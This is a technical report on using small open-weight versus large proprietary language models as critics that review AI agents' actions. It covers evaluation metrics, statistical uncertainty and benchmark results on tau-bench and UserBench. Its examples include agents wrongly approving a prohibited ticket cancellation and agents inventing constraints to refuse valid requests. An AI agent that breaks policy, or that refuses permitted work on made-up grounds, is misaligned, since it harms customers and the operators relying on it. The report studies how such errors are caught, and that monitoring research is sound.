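# Small open models and large proprietary models as critics of agent actions

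## What a critic of agent actions does

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by taking actions such as querying a company's database, clicking through a website, running commands on a computer or writing to a customer. Agents make mistakes, some of them expensive, and one remedy is to have a second language model, the critic, examine what the first model, the actor, does. The critic can be a large proprietary model, which outsiders can reach only through its owner's product or paid interface, or a much smaller open model, whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and run. The small model would usually cost less and its users would control it, so it matters whether it does the job as well as the large one.

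### One cancellation

Suppose a customer asks an airline's AI agent to cancel her flight and refund her. The agent looks up the reservation and finds an economy ticket, booked three days ago without travel insurance, for a flight that is running on schedule. The airline allows a cancellation only if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is for business class, or the customer has insurance that covers her reason. She meets none of these conditions, but the agent tells her that she qualifies. She agrees to the cancellation, and the agent prepares a call to the `cancel_reservation` tool. The customer is fictional, but the four conditions come from an airline policy that researchers use to test agents, and *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) quotes them.

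The lookup, the message and the cancellation call are all actions. The database record and the customer's replies are observations. The alternating sequence of the two, from the first request to the end of the conversation, is a run (most papers write "trajectory"). Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Asymmetric Actor–Critic for Multi-turn LLM Agents*. At turn t the actor has a history hₜ = (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ) of observations o and actions a, and uses it to pick the next action aₜ. A scoring function gives the finished run a value between 0 and 1. A critic is a function that takes the history and a proposed action âₜ and returns text cₜ = C(hₜ, âₜ).

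### What comes out of a critic

A critic's simplest output is a verdict, such as "this cancellation is wrong." Some critics give a number instead, like the one in *ProCeedRL* (2026), which scores the actor's latest action from 0 to 10. The reviewer of customer-service agents in *Beyond Corrected Actions* (2026) judges separately whether each step mattered for the success of the task and whether it was a mistake. This separation makes sense because an agent that opens the wrong reservation and then the right one has made a harmless mistake. A guard model is a critic that judges whether an action is safe or permitted.

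A critic's verdict can be wrong. Passing the cancellation would be a miss, and the airline would lose the price of a ticket. Objecting when another customer cancels a ticket she bought an hour ago would be a false alarm, and she might lose a refund that the policy grants her. A critic can avoid every miss by objecting to everything, so evaluating one requires counting both misses and false alarms.

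A more informative critic also locates the error. In the airline example, the tool call would do the damage, but the agent went wrong a turn earlier, when it told the customer she qualified. If the critic points to that message and to the booking date that contradicts it, the actor (or an engineer reading the log) knows what to fix. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a critic for coding agents, built at Carnegie Mellon, that checks for twelve predefined kinds of error. For each, it reports whether the error is present, the evidence for its finding and how the agent could recover.

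A critic can also give guidance, which is written advice that the actor reads before it continues. In the airline example, the critic might advise the actor to decline the cancellation and explain that no ground for it applies. Researchers differ on how concrete guidance should be. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a critic that finds a problem adds a better next step as a block of code. Gandhi and colleagues forbid their critic to suggest specific commands, as does the critic's prompt in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026). This difference matters when comparing critics, because a critic that writes the next action is doing part of the actor's work. If the run then succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the critic judged well or knew how to do the task.

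### When the critic looks

Jiang and colleagues run their critic before an action takes effect. On customer-service tasks, they call it only for actions that would change the database, such as bookings, modifications and cancellations. The actor proposes an action, the critic comments on it, and the actor reads the comment and rewrites the action. The rewritten action runs without further review, so the critic can't stop an actor that ignores its advice from, for example, cancelling a ticket.

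In one airline run, a customer wanted to switch to a nonstop flight and drop a checked bag. The actor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, was about to process the change with a travel certificate when the critic objected that certificates are non-refundable under the airline's policy. The actor switched to the customer's gift card, which received the $61 refund. Without the critic, the same actor used the certificate and failed the task.

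A critic can also review the agent's work at intervals, as Gandhi and colleagues' critic does after every five or ten steps. That suits coding, where an agent can usually reverse an edit and typically fails slowly, by repeating a command that keeps failing or sticking with its first guess about a bug. In the airline case, the ticket could be gone before the next review. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* lets the actor request a review at any point without using up any of its 50 permitted actions. The drawback is that even a very good critic contributes little if the actor seldom requests a review.

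Other critics review actions after they have been executed. The reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* sees each step this way and blocks nothing. In *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), the critic receives several rounds of the actor's attempt with the official score and gives one or two suggestions. This feedback comes too late to rescue the current task, but it can improve a later attempt or provide material for training the actor. A critic that has the official score has an easier job because it only needs to explain a known failure, so its success is weak evidence about critics that must find failures themselves.

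### Prompted critics and trained critics

The quickest way to get a critic is to write instructions for a general model, which makes it a prompted critic. Any capable model can be set up this way within minutes. Jiang and colleagues, for example, tell the model that it is a policy verifier, then give it the proposed action, the relevant policies and the conversation so far. A trained critic is a model whose weights have been adjusted for the job by one or more of the following methods.

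Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example inputs paired with the outputs developers want, which makes those outputs more probable. For a critic, the input is an agent's run so far and the output is a good critique of it.

Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on outputs written by a stronger model, the teacher. Gandhi and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, a proprietary model from February 2026, as the teacher for critics with 4 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). But supervised fine-tuning does not need a teacher. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned their critic on its own comments, taken from runs on hard tasks where the critic objected at least once and the actor then succeeded.

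Preference training uses pairs of outputs, one better and one worse, and shifts the model towards the better one. After distillation, Gandhi and colleagues sampled ten critiques at a time from their small critic and had another language model pick the best and the worst.

Reinforcement learning scores a model's own outputs and makes the model more likely to produce the kind that scores well. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the scores came from a separate model trained to predict how people would rank critiques.

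### What resembles a critic

Reinforcement learning had its own "critic" well before language models took on the role, and the shared name causes confusion. That older critic is a value function, which estimates how much reward the actor will still collect from its present situation:

V(sₜ) = E[rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T | sₜ]

Here s is the situation, r the reward at each step, T the last step, and E an average over the ways the run might continue. Just before the cancellation call, a value function might return only the number 0.1, with no reference to a 24-hour rule. The number also depends on who is acting, since a better actor would have a higher expected reward in the same situation. A language-model critic instead evaluates whether this action is right given the policy and the facts. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists the value model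 and the verifier, which evaluates a given action, as separate components.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training methods that convert a language-model critic's judgements directly into rewards for single turns. It contrasts them with PROVER, in which the judge only picks out a stretch of the run, and fresh continuations in the environment then determine that stretch's value.

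A program can check an agent too. In τ-bench, the simulated customer-service benchmark that Jiang and colleagues use, a run passes if the final state of the database matches the correct one. This check is dependable because somebody prepared the answer beforehand, but nobody has done that for a real customer's request, and a mismatch does not show which step caused it. Programs can also block a wrong action before it happens. *NOMOS* (2026) compiles a written airline policy into rules that block `cancel_reservation` unless one of the four grounds holds. For the three-day-old economy ticket, these rules are probably enough, and a language model would only add cost.

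A critic becomes useful when a rule depends on something other than a database field. For example, whether insurance covers a customer's reason depends on what she wrote and how it is interpreted. The policy itself can also be unclear. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* contrasts a sentence that prohibits modifying basic economy flights with another that allows cabin changes on all reservations, including basic economy. A checker, whether a model or a program, that applied the first sentence broadly would reject a cabin change that the second permits.

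Finally, an agent can review its own work. Reflexion, a method from 2023, has the agent write a note about a failed attempt and read it on the next try. Ke and colleagues point out that one model can propose an answer, judge it and revise it. According to McAleese and colleagues, self-correction has succeeded more clearly when the model gets additional information while correcting than when it only thinks again. Self-review can overlap with using a separate critic. For example, Jiang and colleagues also tried Claude Sonnet 4 as its own critic, with the same weights but different instructions. It seems reasonable to count that as a critic, because "actor" and "critic" are names for roles and the model had separate instructions for the second role.

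### From code review to agents

The first language-model critics wrote for people. Saunders and colleagues trained models to write critiques in 2022, and in 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train CriticGPT, a model of the GPT-4 family that points out bugs in code written by ChatGPT. On code with naturally occurring errors, human contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT was meant to help people grade short snippets of code, and McAleese and colleagues warned that this setting did not represent future agents. In 2025 Ke and colleagues described a workflow of generator, critic and refiner as an established pattern for agents, and noted its characteristic fault, which is that revision continues until the result gets worse. In the agent studies of 2026, such as those of Jiang and colleagues in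 March and Gandhi and colleagues in June, the critic examines an unfinished run and writes its critique for the actor.

### Small, open and trained

Discussions of "small open critics" tend to conflate a model's size, whether its weights are open, and whether it has been trained for criticism. In this report, a small model has up to about 32 billion parameters. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. Many papers call such models "open source", though strictly that term requires more.

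These properties don't always occur together. GPT-OSS-120B, one of the actors in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments, has open weights but is not small. CriticGPT is proprietary and was trained as a critic. Jiang and colleagues used a small open model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3, as a critic, and their first experiments relied on prompting alone.

McAleese and colleagues trained proprietary critics of several sizes and compared them with ordinary ChatGPT models of the same sizes. They estimated that matching the trained critic at catching deliberately inserted bugs through size alone would take about 30 times as much computation in pre-training, the first and most computation-heavy stage of building a model. They call this extrapolation naive, and it comes from a 2024 study of short pieces of Python. Still, it suggests that training a model as a critic can make up for a much smaller size.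 When a small, open, trained critic beats a large prompted one, the training may explain the entire advantage.

### The question

A defensible comparison of small open and large proprietary critics changes only the critic. It uses one actor and one set of tasks, and gives each critic the same information at the same moment. It tests whether a critic with downloadable weights and up to about 32 billion parameters catches as many wrong actions as the best proprietary model of its day without raising more false alarms, and whether the actor completes as many tasks with its help. Whether a small critic helps an actor at all is too easy a question, since even a weak critic might help, and whether small open models are as good as proprietary ones in general is too broad to answer.

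The condition about information is needed because critics have access to very different information. One version of the reviewer in *Beyond Corrected Actions* gets only the conversation, the policy and the tool descriptions, while the critic in *From Uncertainty to Action* is allowed to inspect the live application as long as it changes nothing. A small model that can inspect the application could well outperform a large one that can't, and size would have little to do with the result.

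If neither critic has been trained for the job and both work from the same prompt, comparing them tests whether the job needs a large model. If only the small critic has been trained, the comparison tests a choice that a company might face, but a win for the small critic would not settle whether the job needs a large model.

The proprietary model's release date matters just as much. Jiang and colleagues report that small Qwen3 critics rival or surpass Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. By October 2026, Anthropic's newest models included Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and the result can't be assumed to hold for them without a new test.

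## What it means for one critic to match another

A claim that a small critic matches a large one can mean that their verdicts are equally accurate, that the actor completes as many tasks with either one's help, or that they achieve as much for the same money. Sometimes the claim compares a small critic trained for the job with a large one that was only given instructions. People often confuse these claims, but two critics can be equal on one measure and differ widely on another.

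### Equal verdicts, unequal help

Suppose an airline tries two critics on the same 100 customer requests. Without a critic, its agent handles 70 correctly and fails 30. The small critic and the large one each object in 24 of the 30 failing runs and, mistakenly, in 7 of the 70 good ones, so both are right about 87 runs. But the small critic only objects, while the large one also names the rule the agent is about to break. With the small critic, the agent fixes 6 failing runs and abandons a correct plan in 5 good ones, a net gain of one task. With the large critic, it fixes 15 and spoils 2, a net gain of 13.

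Suppose the large critic costs 20 cents a request and the small one 1 cent. The airline could spend the difference on extra attempts by the agent in a test copy of the booking system, and let the small critic pick which attempt to carry out. That might recover the missing 12 tasks, but the airline would have to run a trial with a fixed budget to find out. If the small critic won, and the airline had trained only that critic on its policy, the training might explain the result.

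Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, give a formula for the critic's effect on the actor:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

A critic changes the actor's success rate by pr − (1 − p)d, where p is the actor's failure rate without the critic, r is the share of failing tasks that the critic's interventions rescue, and d is the share of successful tasks that they turn into failures. For the airline's small critic, the change is 0.30 × 0.20 − 0.70 × 0.07, or about 0.01. Intervening raises the success rate only if p is greater than d/(r + d), so a critic that helps a weak actor can harm a strong one.

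Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic with 0.6 billion parameters to predict failure, and it separated failing from successful runs very well. When it predicted failure, the system undid the actor's last action and let the actor try again. On a question-answering benchmark, this lowered the success rate of one actor, MiniMax-M2.1, from 64% to 38%, while another, GLM-4.7, stayed at 70%. The critic was somewhat less accurate on MiniMax's runs, but the researchers attribute most of the difference to how each actor responds to interruption. Two critics that perform equally well with one actor therefore might not do so with another.

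When a cheap critic matches an expensive one, the result may depend on help from a large model. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) compares judges on picking the best of 16 written answers, a simpler job than reviewing an agent. Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities without writing any text, picked a correct answer for 90.8% of prompts at about half a cent per prompt. GPT-5.6 with reasoning, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, reached 91.2% at about 8 cents. But Jev had a reference answer to compare against, which GPT-5.6 had written. Without a reference, the best of the study's 14 decision models reached 79.3%.

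### Which critic makes fewer errors?

Even the accuracy of verdicts has no single measure. If 10 of 100 actions are wrong, a strict critic might flag 27 actions, catching 9 of the wrong ones but also flagging 18 correct ones. A lenient critic might flag only 2 correct actions but catch just 5 of the wrong ones.

| Measure | Definition | Strict critic | Lenient critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all verdicts that are right | 81% | 93% |
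| Precision | share of flagged actions that are wrong | 33% | 71% |
| Recall, or sensitivity | share of wrong actions that the critic flags | 90% | 50% |
| Specificity | share of correct actions that the critic passes | 80% | 98% |
| F1 | 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | 85% | 74% |
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) | 0.40 | 0.55 |

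In the formula for kappa, pₒ is the critic's observed agreement with the correct labels, and pₑ is the agreement it would reach if it flagged the same number of actions at random. For the strict critic, pₑ is 0.27 × 0.10 + 0.73 × 0.90 = 0.684.

The lenient critic scores higher on accuracy, precision, F1 and kappa, and the strict one on recall and balanced accuracy. The measures disagree because they weight misses differently relative to false alarms. Accuracy counts the two equally, so with 10 wrong actions and 90 correct ones, a critic that never flags anything would get 90% accuracy and beat the strict critic. Balanced accuracy counts a miss here as heavily as nine false alarms. The strict critic has 4 fewer misses and 16 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. An airline could estimate that ratio, which would be a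 better guide for choosing a critic than any row of the table.

The share of wrong actions, known as the base rate, also affects how critics compare. If half the actions are wrong and each critic keeps its recall and specificity, the strict critic's F1 rises to 0.86 and the lenient one's only to 0.66, which reverses their ranking. If only 1 action in 100 is wrong, about 4% of the strict critic's flags are justified. A test set with many wrong actions can therefore make a critic look far more usable than it would be in deployment. *trajectory-judge* (2026), a study of judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters, accounts for this by recalculating precision for a fault rate of 5%.

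Which of two judges scores better can depend on the metric. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 model responses, of which 8.3% were violations. The first judge had a recall of 76% and a specificity of 85%, and the second had 57% and 92%. The second judge scored higher on F1 and accuracy, but the first scored higher on balanced accuracy, by 81% to 75%.

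Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, and their argument is short. If a model misbehaves at a true rate x, a judge will report the rate

y = recall · x + (1 − specificity) · (1 − x)

When a critic is used to compare two actors' failure rates, a true difference of Δx appears as (recall + specificity − 1) · Δx. The factor in brackets, called Youden's J, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so the critic with the highest balanced accuracy shrinks real differences least. This is a good reason to choose a critic by balanced accuracy for such comparisons. The argument is weaker for a critic that interrupts an actor at work, because the number of false alarms matters and balanced accuracy does not reflect it.

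Papers also differ on what they count as a "positive". In the table, a positive is a wrong action. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, count a successful run as the positive, so their precision is the share of approved runs that succeeded. They chose precision as the main measure because failed runs approved by mistake would contaminate training data. The open-weight Qwen2.5-VL has a precision of 64.3%, compared with 68.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proprietary model from February 2025, but its F1 is slightly higher, at 75.0 compared with 74.7. By their definition, the strict critic in the worked example would have the higher precision, because 99% of the actions it passes are correct, compared with 95% for the lenient critic.

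All of this assumes that the critic always gives a verdict. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) took runs that critics had judged correctly and hid some detail by folding several steps into one. About 31% of the correct verdicts then became wrong or disappeared. With a plain prompt, 15.8% became wrong and 0.7% disappeared. With a prompt for a second, evidence-focused audit, 9.4% became wrong and 39.9% disappeared. The audit prompt would therefore rank higher in a table that counted only wrong verdicts.

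### One model, two thresholds

Many critics return a score, and someone must choose the threshold above which it counts as an objection. The strict and lenient critics could be the same model with different thresholds. With a low threshold, the model flags 27 actions, and with a high one, it flags only the 7 most suspicious. Raising the threshold increases its F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, although it still ranks the 100 actions in the same order of suspicion.

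AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures that ranking. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate (here, the share of correct actions that the critic flags) at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong action gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If straight lines join the two known points to the corners of the graph, the model in the example has an AUROC of about 0.89, whichever threshold the airline picks.

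Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) showed in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that if a critic's scores are calibrated (for example, 30% of the actions scored 0.3 are wrong), the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best achievable F1. The best threshold therefore never exceeds 0.5, and for a critic whose best F1 is 0.6, it is 0.3. A critic with no information does best by flagging every action, which gives an F1 of 0.18 in the example.

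This favours small trained critics in comparisons with large prompted ones. The developer of a trained critic can tune its threshold on labelled data. A prompted proprietary model often returns only "right" or "wrong", and if it flags an action only when an error is more likely than not, its F1 will usually be lower than the best it could achieve. The trained critic may then have a higher F1 even if it is no better at telling good actions from bad.

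A fairer method is to compare critics at the same false positive rate. *SeekJudge* (2026) does this for a judge with 9 billion parameters. On one benchmark, at the false positive rate of a larger rival called CUAJudge, the 9-billion-parameter judge has a recall of 70%, compared with CUAJudge's 54%. On another benchmark, the two have the same recall at CUAJudge's false positive rate.

AUROC can overstate how well a critic judges the actor's behavior when the critic predicts whether whole runs will fail. Some tasks are so hard that nearly every attempt fails, so a critic that recognized those tasks and ignored what the actor did would still rank most failures above most successes. Both *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) and *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) make this point, and the remedy is to compute AUROC among runs of the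 same task. This effect may partly explain the overall AUROC of 0.94 that Vasudev and colleagues report, because they labelled every step by the final outcome of its run and set aside only 21 tasks for testing.

### When a lead could be luck

Suppose an actor succeeds on 60% of 50 tasks with one critic and on 66% with another. Before anyone explains the difference, it is worth asking how much the rates would vary by chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks as a random sample from all the tasks that the benchmark could have contained. The standard error of a success rate p over n tasks with one run each is then

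SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

A rate of 60% measured on 50 tasks has a standard error of 6.9 percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 14 points, in each direction.

Researchers often run each task several times, which helps less than one might expect. Let task i have its own success probability qᵢ, with average p, and let the actor attempt every task K times. The squared standard error is

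SE² = [Var(q) + E(q(1 − q))/K] / n

Var(q) measures how much the tasks differ in difficulty. E(q(1 − q)) measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task, and only this part shrinks with repetition. The first term equals E(q²) − p² and the second, before the division by K, equals p − E(q²), so together they always make p(1 − p). That fixes the two extremes:

- If every task is equally hard, Var(q) is zero, all nK runs behave as independent trials, and SE = √(p(1 − p)/(nK)).
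- If the actor always wins or always loses a given task, the second term is zero, repetition adds no information, and SE = √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 50 tasks, four runs of each and a success rate of 60%, the standard error is between 3.5 and 6.9 points. Finding where it falls in this range requires the results for each task, from which a clustered standard error can be calculated. The published average alone is not enough. In Miller's example, where the chance of success varies evenly across tasks from 0 to 100%, four runs per task halve the variance compared with one run, and further runs can never bring the total reduction above two-thirds.

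Some papers instead report only how much the average varied between repetitions of the benchmark. Wang (2025) objects in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this leaves out the variation due to which tasks the benchmark happens to contain. If every task were either always won or always lost, the reported variation would be zero, but the real standard error in the example would be 6.9 points.

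Testing both critics on the same tasks allows a sharper comparison. Say that with 200 tasks, the actor succeeds on 120 with the first critic and 132 with the second. If all one knows is the two totals, the difference of 6 points has a standard error of 4.8 and could easily be luck. Now suppose the actor succeeds with both critics on 116 tasks, with only the first on 4, and with only the second on 16. The tasks on which the critics gave the same result cancel out, and the standard error of the difference falls to 2.2 points, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. In general,

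Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the covariance is positive whenever the two critics' results tend to agree on which tasks are hard. For a coding test with 164 questions, Wang estimates that two models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable from their totals alone, by 8 points if one compares them question by question, and by 2 to 4 points if one also averages over many runs.

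AUROC is also affected by chance. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), which predicts whether agents' runs will succeed, the 95% intervals typically extend 0.10 in either direction, so two equally good critics could easily score 0.80 and 0.85.

Failing to find a difference between two critics is weak evidence that they match. Subramanian tested the 14 decision models on 180 prompts with reference answers, and their scores ranged from 87.2% to 92.8%. None differed significantly from GPT-5.6 with reasoning, which scored 91.2%, but a model that is really 4 points worse could have produced the same result. To show that two critics match, a researcher should decide beforehand how large a gap would matter, then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit.

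### How good are the labels?

Every measure so far assumes the labels are correct, but people often disagree about what an agent did wrong. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley et al., 2026) tests whether agents that probe websites for security holes stay within the limits a client has set. It checks its judge, Claude Sonnet 5, on 100 runs in which five people had marked every action they considered out of bounds. A run counted as a violation if at least three of the five had marked something in it. The five were unanimous on only 68 runs. Their Fleiss kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.64.

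That limits what a high score can show about any critic. On each of the other 32 runs the vote was 4 to 1 or 3 to 2, so 80% or 60% of the annotators sided with the majority. Measured against the majority label across all the runs, the average annotator would score between 87% and 94%. The judge's 91% falls within that range. A critic that scored 97% would not necessarily apply the rules better than these people do, and might only be better at predicting how these five would vote.

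The judge's other scores vary widely by measure. It caught all 74 violations but also flagged 9 of the 26 clean runs, so its F1 was 94.3% but its specificity was only 65.4%. Flagging all 100 runs would have given an F1 of 85%. Eight of the nine false alarms were on runs that one or two annotators had also flagged, and the judge made only one error on the 68 runs where the annotators were unanimous.

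Caldwell and colleagues had access to these 100 runs while developing the judge, so they also asked an expert to label 100 new ones without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert found no violations that the judge had missed. Specificity, adjusted for how they chose the sample, rose to 90.5%, but precision fell from 89% to 72%. Precision fell despite the higher specificity because violations were rarer. They made up 74% of the first set but, by the paper's figures, only about a fifth of the runs that the second set represents.

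Lù and colleagues had a second person label some of their web runs, and the two annotators agreed on success in 89.3% of cases. When a small critic and a large one are 3 or 4 points apart on labels like these, the first thing to check is whether they differ on clear cases or only on cases where the annotators disagree.

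## Untrained small critics supervising a proprietary agent

Jiang and colleagues at Amazon Web Services kept the actor and tasks the same and changed only the critic, so their study is the most direct test so far of whether a small model can do the critic's job without training. The small models outperformed the only proprietary critic tested, but that critic was the actor's own model, Claude Sonnet 4, which makes the result harder to interpret.

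### What the critics had to check

On τ-bench, the critic's instructions cover two kinds of error. The actor can violate a constraint, for example by cancelling a ticket that is non-cancellable under the policy. It can also invent a constraint and refuse a valid request because of it.

This design has a gap because a wrongful refusal is a message that leaves the database unchanged, so the critic should never see most invented constraints. One of the published examples suggests that the rule was looser in practice. A retail customer had ordered five items for $1,166.98, then noticed that the credit card had only $1,131 left on it. The actor said it could not remove an item and offered to cancel the whole order. The critic, which had extra training in this example, objected to that message and advised the actor to look for cheaper versions of the same products. The actor found three, bringing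 the total down to $1,130.85. The critic was right to object, but it also did part of the actor's work by supplying the plan.

The other benchmark, UserBench, simulates travel planning. The actor must recommend exactly one option for each of two parts of a trip, such as a flight and an apartment. Its constraints are the traveller's preferences rather than a written policy, and these come out gradually in conversation, sometimes only if the actor asks. Three sets of tasks, T-22, T-33 and T-44, have two, three and four preferences for each part of the trip. A recommendation scores 1 if it satisfies every preference at the lowest price, 0.8 if it satisfies them but a cheaper option exists, and 0 otherwise. The critic sees the list of available options when it reviews each final recommendation, and checks whether the actor has overlooked a preference or failed to ask about one.

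### The small critics came out ahead

Each figure below averages five runs of every task. Success rates on τ-bench, with Claude Sonnet 4 always as the actor, were:

| Critic | Retail (115 tasks) | Airline (50 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6956 | 0.5040 | 0.5998 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.7270 | 0.4920 | 0.6095 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.7217 | 0.5280 | 0.6249 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7356 | 0.5280 | 0.6318 |
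| Qwen3-32B | 0.7652 | 0.5400 | 0.6526 |

Scores on UserBench were:

| Critic | T-22 (101 tasks) | T-33 (87 tasks) | T-44 (67 tasks) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3780 | 0.3143 | 0.2907 | 0.3277 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.4046 | 0.3384 | 0.2860 | 0.3430 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.4259 | 0.3197 | 0.3224 | 0.3560 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4356 | 0.3566 | 0.3472 | 0.3798 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.4574 | 0.3611 | 0.3466 | 0.3884 |

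The critics with 8 and 32 billion parameters beat the Claude critic on all five sets of tasks. The 4-billion-parameter critic had a better average than the Claude critic on both benchmarks, but did worse on τ-bench retail and T-33. On the airline tasks and T-44, the actor did slightly worse with the Claude critic than with no critic.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the critic's role does not need a highly capable proprietary model. They explain this by the generation–verification gap, the idea that judging an action takes less capability than choosing it. Their results only partly fit that explanation. Within the Qwen3 family, larger critics generally did better (the exceptions are a tie on the airline tasks and a negligible reversal on T-44). Going from 8 to 32 billion parameters added 2.1 points on τ-bench, almost as much as the 8-billion-parameter critic's 2.2-point lead over Claude.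 Capability therefore still mattered, so a much more capable model should have done better than all three Qwen3 critics unless something else was holding it back.

### Training the 8-billion-parameter critic

The team then trained Qwen3-8B for the role, without a stronger teacher. The difficulty was to find examples of good criticism, since most collections of agent conversations contain only conversations that went well and no critic. Their solution was to replay the tasks behind those conversations and keep the moments when a critic seemed to make a difference:

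1. A language model reads a successful conversation and reconstructs the task behind it, including a test of success.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 attempts the task alone five times. The task counts as hard if at least two attempts fail.
3. On each hard task, Claude works with the untrained critic for another five runs. The researchers keep successful runs in which the critic objected at least once.
4. Every review in a surviving run becomes a training example. The input is the conversation and the proposed action, and the target is what the critic wrote.

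For airlines, this produced 2,363 examples from 403 runs, and the critic objected in 713 of the examples. For retail, it produced 1,184 examples with 259 objections. The source conversations for both domains were synthetic, and each domain got its own critic. UserBench has a separate training set, used to train a single critic for all three difficulty levels. About 81% of the examples in that set contain an objection.

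This method's weakness is that it judges a comment by how the run ended. If an actor ignored a mistaken objection and succeeded anyway, the objection goes into the training data as a good example. Actors also sometimes complete hard tasks by luck, and the critic then gets credit for a recovery it didn't cause.

Training still raised the average on τ-bench from 0.6318 to 0.6546 and on UserBench from 0.3798 to 0.4176. On τ-bench, the trained 8-billion-parameter critic only matched the untrained 32-billion-parameter one. Their retail scores are identical, and the trained critic is ahead by one run out of 250 on the airline tasks. On UserBench it is clearly ahead, by 2.9 points. For customer service, a company that could run the larger model would therefore have gained only a cheaper critic by training the smaller one. Jiang and colleagues tried four learning rates and between 5 and 15 passes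 through the data, and they mention no separate set of tasks for choosing among these settings. If they chose by test score, the reported gains from training are somewhat too high.

### How much of the lead could be luck?

The study reports no error bars, but with 50 airline tasks and five runs of each, a success rate near 50% has a standard error between 3.2 and 7.1 points, depending on how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Even the smaller value gives a 95% interval of about 6 points in each direction, which is more than the 4.8 points between the highest and lowest airline scores in the table. The actor succeeded in 123 of 250 airline runs with the Claude critic and in 132 with Qwen3-8B.

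Retail has more runs but a smaller gap, with 418 successes out of 575 for the Claude critic and 423 for Qwen3-8B. If all runs were independent, the difference between two critics' τ-bench averages would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Qwen3-4B's lead over Claude would then be 0.6 standard errors, Qwen3-8B's 0.9 and Qwen3-32B's 1.7, all below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. The true standard errors could be smaller, because every critic faced the same tasks, or larger, if different critics help on different tasks. Finding out which would require the results for each task.

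UserBench gives somewhat better evidence. A similar rough calculation puts Qwen3-8B's 3.7-point lead at between 1.9 and 2.7 standard errors, depending on whether the two recommendations in a run count as one trial or two. Qwen3-8B also beat Claude on all five sets of tasks, which would happen 1 time in 32 if each were a coin toss. All three Qwen3 models have better averages than Claude, but this adds little evidence because the comparisons share the same Claude runs, and bad luck in those runs would make every Qwen3 model look better.

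In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) put a critic in the loop on the same 115 retail tasks, with GPT-5-mini as the actor, and varied the examples in the critic's prompt. After a sample-size calculation, they ran the whole set ten times with each version of the prompt, twice as many runs as Jiang and colleagues. Most of the differences between versions were still too small to distinguish from chance.

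The Qwen3-8B result is therefore decent evidence that Claude Sonnet 4 was not a much better critic in this setup, but weaker evidence that Claude was worse. The τ-bench results alone are compatible with a true advantage of 2 or 3 points for Claude.

### An actor that checks itself

Even if the lead is real, the Claude critic differs from the Qwen3 critics in at least three ways: it is presumably much larger, it comes from a different developer, and it is the same model as the actor. With only one proprietary critic, the study can't separate the effects of these differences. A large proprietary model from OpenAI or Google might have beaten all three Qwen3 models or also lost to them.

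Using the same model as actor and critic could matter because the two may share errors. Suppose the actor and the critic each misread the policy in 10% of cases. If their misreadings are independent, both misread it in only 1% of cases, and the critic has a chance to catch 90% of the actor's mistakes. If they misread the same sentences in the same way, the critic catches none of them, however capable it is. The critic would make the same mistake about an action proposed by a different model, so this is not favouritism.

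The best measurements of this come from problems with a single correct answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had 37 open-weight models solve problems in mathematics, logic and general knowledge and check each other's solutions. Their main measure is the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points. For strong reasoning models such as Qwen3, gains were smallest when a model checked itself, larger when it checked other models in its family, and largest when it checked models from other families. Better solvers were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

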